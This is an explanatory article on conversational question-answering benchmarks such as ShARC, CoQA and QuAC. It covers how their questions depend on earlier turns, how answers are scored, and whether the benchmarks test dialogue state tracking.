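# Conversational question-answering benchmarks: how they make questions depend on earlier turns, and whether they test dialogue state

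## Questions that depend on earlier turns, and what dialogue state means

Conversational question-answering benchmarks test a computer system by having it read a text and answer a series of questions about it, some of which make sense only in light of earlier ones. For example, someone who has just learned that two politicians are running for governor might ask "Where?", and a system that sees only the text and that word has to guess what the question means. The first large benchmarks of this kind, ShARC, CoQA and QuAC, came out in 2018, and researchers now give multi-turn tests to general assistants as well. A high score does not by itself prove that a system keeps track of what the conversation has settled, because some questions may require much less, and a system can sometimes do well by, for instance, using only the last answer and ignoring earlier turns.

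Reading tests for machines began without conversation. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write up to five questions on a Wikipedia paragraph and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 articles. One question, on a paragraph about the weather, is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and its answer is "gravity". Although the workers wrote their questions in batches, each question stands alone, so its answer stays the same if the others are reordered or removed.

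The first question sequences were about tables. Iyyer, Yih and Chang (2016), in *Answering Complicated Question Intents Expressed in Decomposed Question Sequences*, took 2,022 long questions about Wikipedia tables and had three workers break each one into simpler steps. One long question is about actresses who have won an Emmy, a Grammy, an Oscar and a Tony: of those who won a Tony after 1960, who took the most years to win all four? The steps are to find which actresses have won all four, then "Which of them won a Tony after 1960?", then who of those took longest. The resulting dataset, SQA, has 6,066 sequences. Other groups did similar work with pictures and with knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between people, places and things. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), in *CoQA*, name both kinds of work as the closest to their own, but say that no large reading test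 on plain text had questions that depended on a conversation. Zaib, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Conversational Question Answering*, still divide the field into sequential questions over knowledge bases and conversational reading.

Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023) note in *Conversational Information Seeking* that dialogue researchers use "turn" for everything one speaker says before the other takes over, while papers on information seeking commonly use it for a question together with its answer. The benchmarks use the second meaning, and the conversation history is the transcript of all turns before the current one.

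### Four kinds of dependence

One conversation in CoQA is about a news article on the 2013 race for governor of Virginia. According to the article, the Democrat, Terry McAuliffe, has not trailed in a poll since May, and the Republican, Ken Cuccinelli, will concede in Richmond on Tuesday unless a miracle happens. The questioner asks what the candidates are running for (governor), then "Where?" (Virginia), then who the Democratic candidate is (McAuliffe). The next questions are "Who is his opponent?" (Cuccinelli), "What party does he belong to?" (Republican) and "Which of them is winning?" (McAuliffe).

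Answering "Who is his opponent?" requires resolving a reference. "His" refers to the man in the previous answer, and the article alone is not enough to identify him, because each candidate is the other's opponent. In the next question, "he" refers to Cuccinelli instead.

"Where?" is short for "Where are the candidates running for governor?", and everything after the first word comes from the previous turn. Reddy and colleagues point out that without that turn, the answer could also be Richmond.

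Answering "Which of them is winning?" requires combining several earlier answers. "Them" refers to McAuliffe, from the third answer, and Cuccinelli, from the fourth, and the turn just before the question names neither man. Questions asked in sequence don't always require this. In SQA, 27% of the questions select a subset of the previous answer and another 19% ask for a different column of the same table rows, so the previous answer supplies all the context for nearly half the dataset.

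The fourth kind is taking account of a later correction. The Virginia conversation has none, and one would be hard to add because the article already establishes who the candidates are. Corrections matter when the conversation supplies facts that the text cannot. Suppose a user tells a benefits assistant that she is 64 and works part time, says a few turns later that she misspoke and is 65, and then asks "Do I qualify?" The assistant has to remember the part-time job from the first message and replace 64 with 65.

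Only the last two kinds always require a system to look beyond the latest turn, but references and omissions sometimes do too. Gupta, Rawat and Yu (2020), in *Conversational Machine Comprehension*, describe returning to an earlier topic as a normal part of conversation, and Reddy and colleagues suspect that pronouns refer further back than omissions do. Still, the latest turn is usually enough. Reddy and colleagues took 300 CoQA questions of one or two words and had people answer them with varying amounts of history. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, people scored 19.9 with no history, 79.8 with the latest turn, 85.3 with the latest two and 86.4 with all of it. However, choosing such short questions favours omissions and excludes questions such as "Which of them is winning?"

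The same team also sorted 150 questions by hand and found that 30.5% did not depend on the history, 49.7% had an explicit marker such as "he" or "it", and 19.8% depended on it implicitly, as "Where?" does. Combination and correction have no category of their own, so the count doesn't show how common they are.

A question is strictly history-dependent only if the text and the question together do not determine its correct answer. "Which of them is winning?" does not meet this definition, though its wording suggests that it depends on earlier turns. The article's opening mentions two candidates, one of whom is plainly ahead, so a reader who never saw the conversation would still answer McAuliffe.

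### Dialogue state and the transcript

Dialogue state is the record of what a conversation has settled so far, in the form a system needs to choose its next response. The notion comes from task-oriented systems, such as those that book hotels or look up buses. In these systems, the state is a set of fields, called slots, and the user's messages supply their values. The survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) gives the example of a travel clerk with the entry "book day = Friday". The system carries such entries from one turn to the next and uses them to decide what to do.

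*The Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Williams, Raux and colleagues, 2013) turned dialogue state tracking into a contest. It used over 15,000 telephone calls to automated systems that gave out bus times in Pittsburgh. Nine slots covered the route, the date, the time, and three details each for the origin and the destination. Because speech recognisers often misheard callers, each competing program assigned probabilities to the candidate values at every turn and did not have to choose one. *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025) and much of the field call this set of probabilities a belief state.

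In the first contest, the organisers assumed that a caller's goal stayed the same unless the caller started over. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) moved to restaurant search and let callers change their minds, which they did in around 40% of the calls. In a sample call, the user wants a cheap place in the north, hears of one, and asks for others like it, maybe in the south. The area slot then changes from north to south, while the price stays "cheap". Each slot holds the value that the user asserted most recently, but this rule was harder to apply to noisy speech. One baseline program kept whichever value it had recognised with the most confidence, so it was slow to register a change. It had all the user's constraints right at 61.9% of the scored turns. A second baseline, with a simple way for new values to replace old ones, reached 71.9%,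 and the best entry reached 78.4%.

Unlike the state, the transcript holds everything both sides said, in order, including what no longer applies. The transcript of that call includes both north and south, while the state has only south. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) describes the state as "an abstracted representation of the previous turns", and producing that abstraction is the hard part. A system that receives the whole transcript has all the information, but it must still work out which parts apply.

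The organisers of the tracking contests had the correct state for every turn and compared each program's state with it. The reading benchmark CoQA has labelled answers but no labelled states, so a correct answer is at best indirect evidence about state. ShARC's task is closer to state tracking. Its systems decide whether a rule applies to a user and may first ask the user yes/no questions, so the natural state is a list of the rule's conditions, each one met, failed or still open.

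### How the benchmarks score an answer

Most reading benchmarks compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer that a person gave. Take the CoQA question "Who had to rescue her?", with the reference "the coast guard", and suppose that a system answers "the coast guard ship". SQuAD and CoQA both ignore articles and punctuation, which leaves three words in the system's answer and two in the reference. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, here 2/3. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the system produced, here 2/2, or 1. Word-overlap F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

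F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (4/3) / (5/3) = 0.8

That is 80 on the usual 0-to-100 scale. The same answer would score 0 on exact match. When several people have answered a question, SQuAD uses the highest F1 against any of their answers, and a system's score is the average over all questions. Human F1 is 86.8 on SQuAD and 88.8 on CoQA.

The measure counts shared words and does not account for meaning. In CoQA, the answer to a question about when a politician will be sworn in is "6 p.m local time", and a system that answered "8 p.m. local time" would still score 75. Conversely, "yes" and "she loved it" are both good answers to whether Jenny liked her new room, but they share no words. Reddy and colleagues collect four human answers to each test question, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

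BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a system's sentence also occur in a reference sentence, and penalizes sentences that are too short. ShARC uses it to score the questions a system asks the user, which can be worded in many acceptable ways.

Accuracy is enough for scoring decisions, but it comes in two versions. Micro accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and macro accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. Suppose a test has 100 decisions, of which 70 should be "yes", 20 "no" and 10 "ask the user something". A program that always answers "yes" has a micro accuracy of 70% and a macro accuracy of (100 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 33%. A wide gap between the two often means that a system does poorly on the rarer classes.

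### Testing whether the history matters

The most common check, called a history ablation, is to remove some or all of the history and see how far the score falls. The experiment with 300 short questions was a history ablation with people as the subjects. A fall shows that something in the history was useful, but not that the system understood the reference. Reddy and colleagues found that successive CoQA questions tend to stay in the same part of the passage or move to an adjacent part, so the previous answer is a good hint about where to look, even for a system that cannot tell who "he" is. If the score does not fall, the questions may not need the history, or the system may never have learned to use it.

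In SQA, ignoring the history may explain only part of the gap in accuracy between first and second questions. Iyyer and colleagues ran a program that treated every question as if it were the first, and it got 48.7% of first questions right and 25.8% of second ones. The questions also differ in kind, since 51% of first questions just ask for a whole column of the table, against 18% of second questions. The team then replaced words like "ones" and "them" with each noun phrase from the previous question in turn, and counted a success if any version worked. Accuracy rose by only about two points. Sometimes the word referred to the previous answer, which the replacement did not supply, and in many cases the program failed even with the reference resolved.

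Altering the history is a more precise test than removing it, because the tester can predict how the right answer should change. If the third question in the Virginia conversation asks for the Republican candidate instead, and its answer becomes Cuccinelli, then the answer to "Who is his opponent?" should become McAuliffe. A system that still answers Cuccinelli has not used the altered turn. The altered conversation must remain consistent with the article. Merely swapping the names in the answers makes the conversation contradict the article, and a system that then answers from the article is not obviously wrong.

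A third check examines the dataset rather than the system under study. The tester writes a program that cannot have the skill in question, such as one that never sees the text, and measures how well it does. A high score reveals a shortcut, a regularity in the data that leads to correct answers without the skill. Williams and colleagues included two very simple programs in their contest. One always answered that none of the candidate values was right, and the other kept the value with the highest confidence so far. In two of the four test sets, fewer than half of the 27 entries beat both. A high score for a simple program doesn't show that any particular system takes the shortcut, only that the system's score can't rule this out. If the simple program does badly, the tester has ruled out only that one shortcut.

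The single-turn control gives the system the same task in one message. For one question this can be a stand-alone rewrite, such as "Who is Terry McAuliffe's opponent in the race for governor of Virginia?", and for a whole conversation it is a single message with all the facts in it. The difference between the two scores shows how much harder the conversation makes the task, provided the tasks are the same. SQA comes close to having such a control, because each sequence has to end in the answer to the original long question. The program that ignored history scored 37.0% on the collection those long questions came from and 32.8% on SQA. But Iyyer and colleagues had kept only questions of nine or more words whose answers were cells of the table, so the two scores are for different sets of questions. Even a well-matched control does not identify what made the conversation harder, which could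 be its length, its pronouns or a change of mind halfway. Equal scores are ambiguous too, since a good system may do just as well on a conversation in which each question needs only the previous answer.

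## ShARC (2018): a rule, a scenario and follow-up questions

In ShARC (Shaping Answers with Rules through Conversation), the text is a rule and the answer depends on the circumstances of the person asking, whereas answers in SQuAD are stretches of the text itself. Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues built ShARC mostly from government web pages on subjects such as benefits, taxes and traffic law (*Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, 2018). People who ask about such rules often leave out a fact that the answer depends on, and a human adviser has to ask for it. ShARC tests whether a system can work out that a fact is missing and ask the right question.

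The main example is about National Insurance, the contributions that help pay for the British state pension and some other benefits. A user asks, "Do I need to carry on paying UK National Insurance?" The system also receives the rule text and a scenario, which is a short description of the user's circumstances. Here the scenario is "I am working for an employer in Canada." Under the rule, people who go abroad to work for an employer outside the European Economic Area (EEA) carry on paying for the first 52 weeks. If the system knows that Canada is not in the EEA, it can tell from the scenario that the employer is outside the EEA. It still doesn't know how long the user has been away, so the correct response is the follow-up question "Have you been working abroad 52 weeks or less?" The user replies that they have. The system then gets the same question, scenario and rule text, with this exchange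 added as the conversation history, and the correct response is now "Yes".

The input is x = (q, r, h, s), where q is the user's question, r the rule text, h the history and s the scenario. The history is a list of pairs (f₁, a₁), …, (fₙ, aₙ), where each f is a follow-up question and each a is its answer, Yes or No. The history and the scenario can both be empty. The output is Yes, No, Irrelevant (if the rule text has nothing to do with the question) or the wording of a new follow-up question. An instance is one input with its correct output, and ShARC scores each instance separately. Because every input includes its rule text, the system does not have to search for the right rule.

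The rule text is often only an excerpt, and the correct output has to follow from it. *Guidance on Social Security abroad*, which the British tax authority HMRC last updated in July 2025, limits the 52-week rule to people not covered by a social security agreement, and Canada has such an agreement with the UK. According to East Cambridgeshire District Council's *National Insurance if you go abroad*, someone who starts working for an employer in a country with such an agreement usually pays contributions there instead. The "Yes" in the example therefore follows from the excerpt but would probably be bad advice today. A system needs outside knowledge to place Canada outside the EEA, but it will answer incorrectly if it also applies its knowledge of the agreement.

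### How the team built the conversations

Saeidi and colleagues divided the writing of each example into stages and left some of the choices to a program. They expected two problems if one worker read a rule and wrote the question, the scenario and the whole dialogue. Workers might tend to answer "yes" to the follow-up questions or concentrate on the first condition in the rule, and crowd workers make more mistakes on complicated tasks.

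The rules in ShARC come from 264 documents on ten websites, including those of the British government and the US tax and immigration services. A program grouped each paragraph with its bulleted list and split long passages so that annotators could read them easily. This produced 948 rule texts.

Expert annotators then wrote one question for each rule text. The question had to match the rule's topic but leave out the facts needed to answer it, as "Do I qualify?" does. Otherwise, some questions would have included enough detail to be answered without asking the user anything.

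In the next stage, a crowd worker played the adviser and a program called the virtual user played the person asking. The worker read the rule text and the original question, then typed a follow-up question. The virtual user replied "yes" or "no" at random, which removed the workers' bias towards "yes". If the worker could now answer the original question, they entered the final answer. Otherwise, they asked another follow-up question.

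A random reply covers only one of the possible paths through a rule. To cover the others, the team gave the same dialogue with the opposite reply to other workers, until every question had a continuation for both "yes" and "no" and the dialogues formed a decision tree. If both replies to a question led directly to the same final answer, the question was redundant or someone had made a mistake, so the team cut that part of the tree and had workers redo it. Before continuing someone else's dialogue, workers had to confirm that it made sense.

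Other workers wrote the scenarios. Each saw one or more follow-up questions and replies from a dialogue and described a person who would give those replies. For example, a worker who saw "Are you working or preparing for work?" with the reply "No" wrote about someone who had been laid off and could not look for a job yet. The team asked workers to paraphrase, so that a system could not rely on matching words between the scenario and the rule. The team also mixed in a question from an unrelated dialogue, because real people tend to mention irrelevant details. They then removed the turns used to write the scenario from the dialogue and kept the rest as history, so a system can learn those facts only from the scenario.

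At this point every question matched its rule text and every scenario answered at least one follow-up question, so a system could have learned to assume both. The team therefore added pairs in which the question came from a different document than the rule text, and the correct output is Irrelevant. For example, they paired "Can I get Working Tax Credit?" with a rule about motorcycle helmets. They also added scenarios from other rules, which a good system should ignore. To avoid picking a scenario that happened to be useful for the new rule, they compared the follow-up questions it was based on with those of the new rule and rejected it if any two were too similar.

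All this took two weeks. The team paid $0.15 for a question, $0.11 for a part of a dialogue and $0.20 for a scenario, for a total of about $1,800.

### One rule as a tree

One of the rules concerns Statutory Maternity Leave, the leave that British law guarantees to new mothers. The wording is still the same on the British government's page *Maternity pay and leave*: you qualify if "you're an employee not a 'worker'" and if "you give your employer the correct notice". (In British employment law, a "worker" has a looser contract and fewer rights than an employee.) The question is "Do I qualify for Statutory Maternity Leave?" If the annotator asks about the conditions in order, the tree has two follow-up questions and three final answers. Each of these is the correct output for one history, so the tree yields five instances:

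| History | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Empty | "Are you an employee?" |
| Employee: no | No |
| Employee: yes | "Have you given your employer the correct notice?" |
| Employee: yes. Correct notice: no | No |
| Employee: yes. Correct notice: yes | Yes |

The tree depends on how the conditions combine. If either condition were enough, "Employee: yes" would lead straight to Yes, and "Employee: no" would lead to the question about notice. The rule text lists the conditions as two bullet points with no "and", "or" or "all of the following", so a system needs outside knowledge to determine that maternity leave requires both. Saeidi and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in 13% of a sample of 100 rules, and found that 41% of the rules had alternatives, any one of which was enough.

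Suppose the instance has a scenario, such as "I've had a permanent job as an accountant at the same firm for six years." This meets the first condition, so the tree no longer includes the question about employment, and three instances remain. With an empty history, the correct output is the question about notice. The answer is Yes if she has given notice and No if not. A system that overlooks the scenario will ask whether she is an employee, which would be correct without the scenario. If the scenario instead shows that she is a "worker" and not an employee, the tree has only one instance, with the answer No.

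A scenario can also settle the later condition. Suppose the user has written to her manager in good time, but the scenario doesn't say anything about her contract. The system should ask whether she is an employee, and can give a final answer after either reply. If she says no, her letter no longer matters, because the conversation will never reach the question about notice. The team deleted instances like this, where the scenario concerned a part of the tree that the conversation could no longer reach.

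### From 948 rules to 32,436 instances

The team got 6,058 instances without a scenario from the trees. Saeidi and colleagues describe these as the nodes of the trees, but the number seems to include the mismatched questions too. In 1,607 of the instances, the correct output is a follow-up question. A tree of yes/no questions always has one more final answer than it has questions, so the 948 trees have 2,555 final answers and 4,162 nodes in all. That leaves 1,896 instances, exactly two for each rule text, whose answer is presumably Irrelevant. The remainder is also exactly two for each rule text within the training, development and test sets.

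If so, the average tree has only 1.7 questions, slightly fewer than the maternity leave tree. Some rules are much more complicated, but most ShARC conversations are short, and in many there is very little to keep track of.

Workers wrote 6,637 scenarios, about seven per rule text. Combining the instances with these scenarios and with the irrelevant ones gave 37,087 instances. The team then deleted 4,651 whose scenario concerned an unreachable part of the tree, leaving 32,436. About four in five of these have a scenario.

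ShARC has 21,890 training instances, 2,270 development instances and 8,276 test instances. No source document contributes to more than one set, so the test rules do not appear in the training or development data. Systems can still learn regularities that hold across rules.

### How reliable the answers are

To check the dialogues, the team had three workers each respond to the same 200 rule texts and questions. The workers agreed on the type of response (Yes, No or a follow-up question) in 72.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, averaged 0.82 for pairs of workers. When two workers both asked a follow-up question, their wording was often similar, with an average BLEU score of 71 for single words and 58 for sequences of up to four words.

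The team measured human accuracy at 93.9% by treating the second worker's response as the human attempt and the majority response as correct. The majority seems to have included the second worker's own vote. If so, that worker could be wrong only when the other two agreed on a different answer, which inflates the figure. The sample also had no scenarios or irrelevant questions, so the figure is a poor guide to how well people would do on the full task.

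Two experts judged random samples of 100 scenarios. They approved an average of 89 scenarios written by workers who had passed a qualification test and further checks, but 38 by workers who had not. Experts also found errors in 8% of the mismatched questions and 5% of the instances with irrelevant scenarios.

The largest source of noise was the assumption that a scenario is relevant only to the follow-up questions from which a worker wrote it. ShARC's guide to the dataset, *Shaping Answers with Rules through Conversation*, gives an example about the Winter Fuel Payment, which people living in Cyprus, France, Gibraltar or Greece cannot get. The scenario, that the user lives in the UK, replaces the questions about Gibraltar and Greece, while the history keeps those about Cyprus and France, both answered "No". The guide presents this as realistic because people do repeat themselves. But if the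 same scenario came with an empty history, the dataset would treat "Do you live in Cyprus?" as the correct output, although the scenario already answers it. Saeidi and colleagues estimate that errors of this type affected about 10% of instances. They had experts check every error-prone instance in the development and test sets and correct it if necessary, but they do not mention doing this for the training set.

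Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, tested a system built around a language model and examined 160 of its 470 errors on the development set. They judged 36% of these to be borderline cases in which the system's response could also count as correct. In several cases about a tax exemption for items sold to charity, the system asked whether the user was selling to an eligible charity, whereas the reference answer assumed this. If the sample is representative, about 7% of the development set is open to this kind of dispute, which matters when competing systems are only a point or two apart.

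Outright contradictions are rare in ShARC. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found only two groups of instances with identical inputs but different correct outputs. The groups contain five instances in total, none of them in the test set. In the development set's group, the correct output is No for one instance and a follow-up question for another. Their only other difference is in the "evidence" field, which lists the facts a system should get from the scenario and which systems are not allowed to see.

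### What a system has to infer from a scenario

Saeidi and colleagues sorted 100 scenarios by the reasoning needed to get from the scenario to the reply. Some scenarios need more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reasoning | Follow-up question and reply | Scenario | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Has your wife reached state pension age?" Yes | She has just reached it | 25% |
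| Dates | "Did you own it before April 1982?" Yes | The user bought the property in June 1980 | 10% |
| Geography | "Do you normally live in the UK?" No | The user is a resident of Germany | 7% |
| Numbers | "Do you work less than 24 hours a week between you?" No | The couple work at least 90 hours a week between them | 12% |
| Paraphrase | "Are you working or preparing for work?" No | The user has lost a job and can't look for another yet | 19% |
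| Implication | "Are you the baby's father?" No | His girlfriend is having a baby by her ex | 51% |

Half of the scenarios require common sense or outside knowledge, so ShARC tests more than memory of a conversation. A system that wrongly asks about a condition may have lost track of what it knows or failed to draw an inference from one sentence. The score does not distinguish between the two.

### The first systems

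The team first tested systems on the 1,601 test instances without a scenario. Each system had to choose between Yes, No, Irrelevant and "more". Choosing "more" meant that the system needed to ask a follow-up question, but it did not have to write the question.

| System | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.4% | 25.0% |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 55.5% | 51.1% |
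| Convolutional neural network | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Hand-written heuristic | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Random forest | 80.8% | 79.7% |

The heuristic is a short list of rules that consider how many words the question and the rule text share, whether the conditions are alternatives or all necessary, and whether only one of the two texts contains a negation. It uses nothing from the history except the reply to the last follow-up question, yet it got nearly four in five of these decisions right. The random forest, a large set of small decision trees that vote, used hand-chosen features and did less than two points better. Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Conversational QA*, later found four patterns in the data that make such shortcuts possible.

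Writing the follow-up question was harder. Workers had reused many words from the rule texts, so even a program that repeated the last sentence of the rule text got a BLEU score of 31 for single words. A neural network that could copy words from the rule text got 34, and a hand-written question generator got 53. For sequences of up to four words, the generator scored 34, while questions written by two workers scored 58 when compared with each other.

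In the third experiment, the system had to decide from a scenario whether the reply to a follow-up question was yes, no or impossible to tell. A logistic regression on word frequencies had the best micro accuracy, 68.2%. But "impossible to tell" was correct for 4,003 of the 5,866 test cases, which is also 68.2%, and the regression's macro accuracy was 33.3%, the same as always choosing one of the three classes. It had apparently learned to give one answer almost every time. A neural network designed for this kind of inference had a lower micro accuracy, 49.2%, and its macro accuracy was hardly better than chance.

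The system for the full task combined the best components. The random forest decided whether to answer or ask, the generator wrote any question, and the logistic regression checked whether the scenario already answered it. If so, the system was meant to move on to the next question. It reached 61.9% micro accuracy and 68.9% macro accuracy, the best result of 2018. Because the logistic regression almost never found an answer in a scenario, the system must have made almost no use of the scenarios, which probably explains much of the drop from 80.8%. Macro accuracy was higher than micro accuracy probably because Irrelevant is both the rarest class and one of the easiest to recognise. A single neural network for the whole task reached only 44.8% micro and 42.8% macro accuracy.

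A public competition on the full task ran from 2018 to 2024, and the best entry on the ShARC leaderboard had a micro accuracy of 77.9%. The organisers published the test set on 9 February 2024, so newer language models may have seen the answers in training.

### Whether such a system would help people

Saeidi and colleagues also ran a user study to test whether a system that did the task well would be useful. They gave each of 100 scenarios and questions to five people. Some people read the rule text and worked out the answer themselves. Others never saw the rule text and only answered an agent's yes-or-no follow-up questions, based on the scenario. People who used the agent were right 93% of the time, compared with 68% for those who read the rule text. The people who used the agent also finished more than twice as fast according to the paper's main text, or almost twice as fast according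 to its appendix.

The agent followed the annotators' own trees and was not one of the systems described above, so it always asked the reference question and drew the reference conclusion. People who used it could go wrong only by misjudging a fact in the scenario. People without it could also interpret the rule differently from the annotators, which the study counted as a mistake. The study is good evidence that people find such rules hard to apply, but it cannot show how much an imperfect system would help them.

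### Which conditions are settled, and which remain

To reach the right response by applying the rule, a system has to work out which conditions the history and scenario have settled, how the conditions combine, and whether any remaining condition could still change the answer. In the maternity leave example, it has to keep track of the fact that the user is an employee and that it is still unknown whether she has given notice. Both conditions are necessary, so it should ask about notice. If she were not an employee, the right response would be No, whether or not she had given notice.

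That list is a dialogue state, and the dataset comes close to including one. In the Winter Fuel example, the history contains the replies about Cyprus and France, and the hidden evidence field contains those about Gibraltar and Greece. Together they cover every condition. But the official scores only compare the output with the reference, so a system that correctly guesses "Yes" gets the same credit as one that has checked all four countries.

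ShARC's conversations are also simpler to track than real ones. The virtual user answers each follow-up question once and never retracts an answer, so the status of a condition never changes once it is settled. The data has no cases like a user saying that she has given notice and then realising that she sent the letter to the wrong address.

Finally, ShARC uses gold history, meaning that at each turn the system receives the annotators' earlier questions instead of its own. If the system asks an irrelevant question at the start of a conversation, it loses credit for that instance, but the next one begins as if it had asked the right question. By contrast, *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduced a benefits test in which an agent asks a user its own questions until it is ready to decide, using as few turns as possible.

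## CoQA and QuAC (2018): conversations about a text

In CoQA and QuAC, unlike in ShARC, the user asks all the questions and the system only answers. The facts are all in a passage, so earlier turns are mainly needed to understand the current question. The conversations are between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with one worker asking and the other answering. Both workers could read the passage in CoQA, but only the one answering could in QuAC, which explains most of the differences between the datasets.

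### CoQA: both workers read the passage

One CoQA passage gives the founding dates of several anthropological societies. The questioner asks who disagreed with Darwin (Rudolph Virchow), what he founded (the Berlin Society of Anthropology) and "In what year?" (1869). After some questions about the societies of Madrid, Vienna and Italy, the questioner asks whether the American Anthropological Association came before or after the Italian one (after), and then "In what year?" again (1902). The passage and the wording of the question are the same both times, so a reader needs the earlier turns to know which date to give.

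Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce exchanges like this. They told questioners in the instructions that good questions build on earlier ones, so the amount of dependence in CoQA is partly the designers' choice and doesn't measure how people talk unprompted. They also picked passages that mention several people or things, because a passage about one person tends to produce a conversation only about that person.

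A questioner who can see the passage may copy its words, which lets a system find the answer by matching them. To discourage this, CoQA's interface showed an alert whenever the questioner typed a word from the passage and asked for a different one. This worked fairly well. In a sample of 150 questions, 29.8% shared an important word with the text that supported the answer, and 43.0% paraphrased that text. The other 27.2% required some inference, such as working out that Joey is male because the story refers to him as "him".

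The answerer first highlighted the text that supported the answer. The interface copied it into the answer box, and the answerer edited it into a natural reply. If the question is "How many?" and the text names three visitors, the highlighted text is the sentence about them and the answer is "Three". Most edits were small, and about two-thirds of the answers appear word for word in the passage, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Most of the rest are "yes" or "no". Systems aren't given the highlighted text during testing.

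The extra reference answers were harder to collect than they would be for stand-alone questions, because each answer shapes the questions after it. In the conversation about the Virginia governor's race, someone could reasonably have answered "Who is his opponent?" with "a Republican candidate", but then nobody would have asked "What party does he belong to?" The team therefore had each new worker answer a question, see the original answer, and then try to predict the original answer to the next question. In a pilot, this raised the human score by 5.4 points.

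### QuAC: only the teacher reads the passage

In *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), one worker was the teacher and the other the student. The teacher had a section of a Wikipedia article, usually about a person. The student saw only the section's title and the article's first paragraph, and asked questions to learn as much as possible about the section.

The teacher could answer only by selecting one stretch of the section, at most 30 words or punctuation marks long, or by marking the question as having no answer. The teacher also marked whether the answer was yes, no or neither, and whether the student should, could or should not follow up. The follow-up signal let the teacher steer the student, who could not see the section, towards its interesting parts. A conversation ended after twelve answers, after more than two questions without an answer, or when either worker decided to stop.

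In one conversation, the section is "Origin & History" from the article on the cartoon character Daffy Duck. The student asks about Daffy's origin, and the teacher answers that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*. The student then asks, "What was he like in that episode?" A few turns later, the student asks, "How has he changed?", and the teacher answers that he used to be less anthropomorphic. The student follows up with "In what other ways did he change?" To answer well, a system has to know which changes the teacher has already mentioned.

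| | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | about 8,400 | 13,594 |
| Questions | 127,000 | 98,407 |
| Questions per conversation | 15.2 | 7.2 |
| Who sees the text | Both workers | The teacher |
| Source of texts | Stories, literature, school exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit, science | Wikipedia, mostly on people |
| Form of answer | Free text with a marked supporting span | A span of the text, with signals |
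| Average answer | 2.7 words | 14.6 words and punctuation marks |
| Questions the text does not answer | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| Human F1 on the test set | 88.8 | 81.1 |

CoQA's questioners already know what the passage contains, so they ask about details in it. QuAC's students ask broader questions. About half don't have a simple fact as the answer ("What was her childhood like?"), and one in five can't be answered from the section. The human F1 for QuAC excludes the roughly 10% of questions on which people agreed least. With those included, it is 74.7.

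### The human equivalence score

Word-overlap F1 is harder to interpret when a question has several good answers. Suppose five people answer "How has he changed?" and choose different passages, so their average F1 against each other is only 50. A system that scores 55 on this question has done as well as a person, but the same score would be poor on a question about a date, where people agree almost perfectly.

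Choi and colleagues therefore introduced the human equivalence score, or HEQ. For each question, they check whether the system's F1 is at least as high as the average human F1 on that question. HEQ-Q is the percentage of questions that pass, and HEQ-D is the percentage of conversations in which every question passes. Their best baseline reached an HEQ-Q of 54.8 and an HEQ-D of 4.0 on the test set.

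HEQ-D is a strict measure. A system that passes each question with 90% probability, independently of the others, would pass only about 48% of seven-question conversations (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). However, HEQ-D only combines the results for single questions, so it doesn't test whether a system can follow a whole conversation. It doesn't check whether the answers are consistent with each other, and the system receives gold history at every turn, so an early mistake can't mislead it later.

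### How many questions depend on the conversation

The CoQA and QuAC papers each report on a sample of questions sorted by hand. In CoQA, about 70% of the 150 sampled questions depended on the conversation history, though with a sample of this size that share could be off by about seven percentage points.

Choi and colleagues found that 86 of 100 sampled QuAC questions were contextual, meaning that they referred to the subject of the article, the conversation, or both; 61% referred to the subject and 44% to the conversation. The total doesn't by itself show that QuAC is more conversational than CoQA, because a question that refers to the subject may not depend on earlier turns. For example, "When did he start painting?" refers to the subject of a section called "Paul Cézanne: Early years". A system receives the title along with the text, so it can tell who "he" is without any history.

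The paper's text gives these two percentages as shares of the 86 contextual questions, but its table lists them next to the 86% as if they were shares of all 100. The table is probably right, because no whole number of questions out of 86 rounds to 61%. In that case, 44% of QuAC questions refer back to the conversation, compared with about 70% in CoQA. If the text is right, the QuAC share is about 38%.

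Datasets of stand-alone rewrites provide a larger check. For *Can You Unpack That?*, Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber had crowd workers rewrite 40,527 QuAC questions so that people could understand them without the conversation. Only 666 of the 5,571 questions in their test set (12%) needed no rewriting, according to *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (Vakulenko, Tu and colleagues, 2020). This is close to the 14% that Choi and colleagues classed as not contextual. It has the same limitation, though, because a rewrite that just replaces "he" with "Paul Cézanne" adds nothing that isn't in the article's title.

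Elgohary and colleagues also found pronouns in 53.9% of QuAC questions and wrote a simple program that replaced the first pronoun in a question with the article's title. In about a third of cases, the result was nearly identical to the human rewrite. They concluded that the other two-thirds need more than pronoun replacement. That share is probably too high, because two people's rewrites of the same question often differ as well. But some questions clearly do need more. One asks whether a writer had "any more works than those 3", and the three titles come up at different points in the conversation. The program they trained to rewrite questions left out two of the three titles here.

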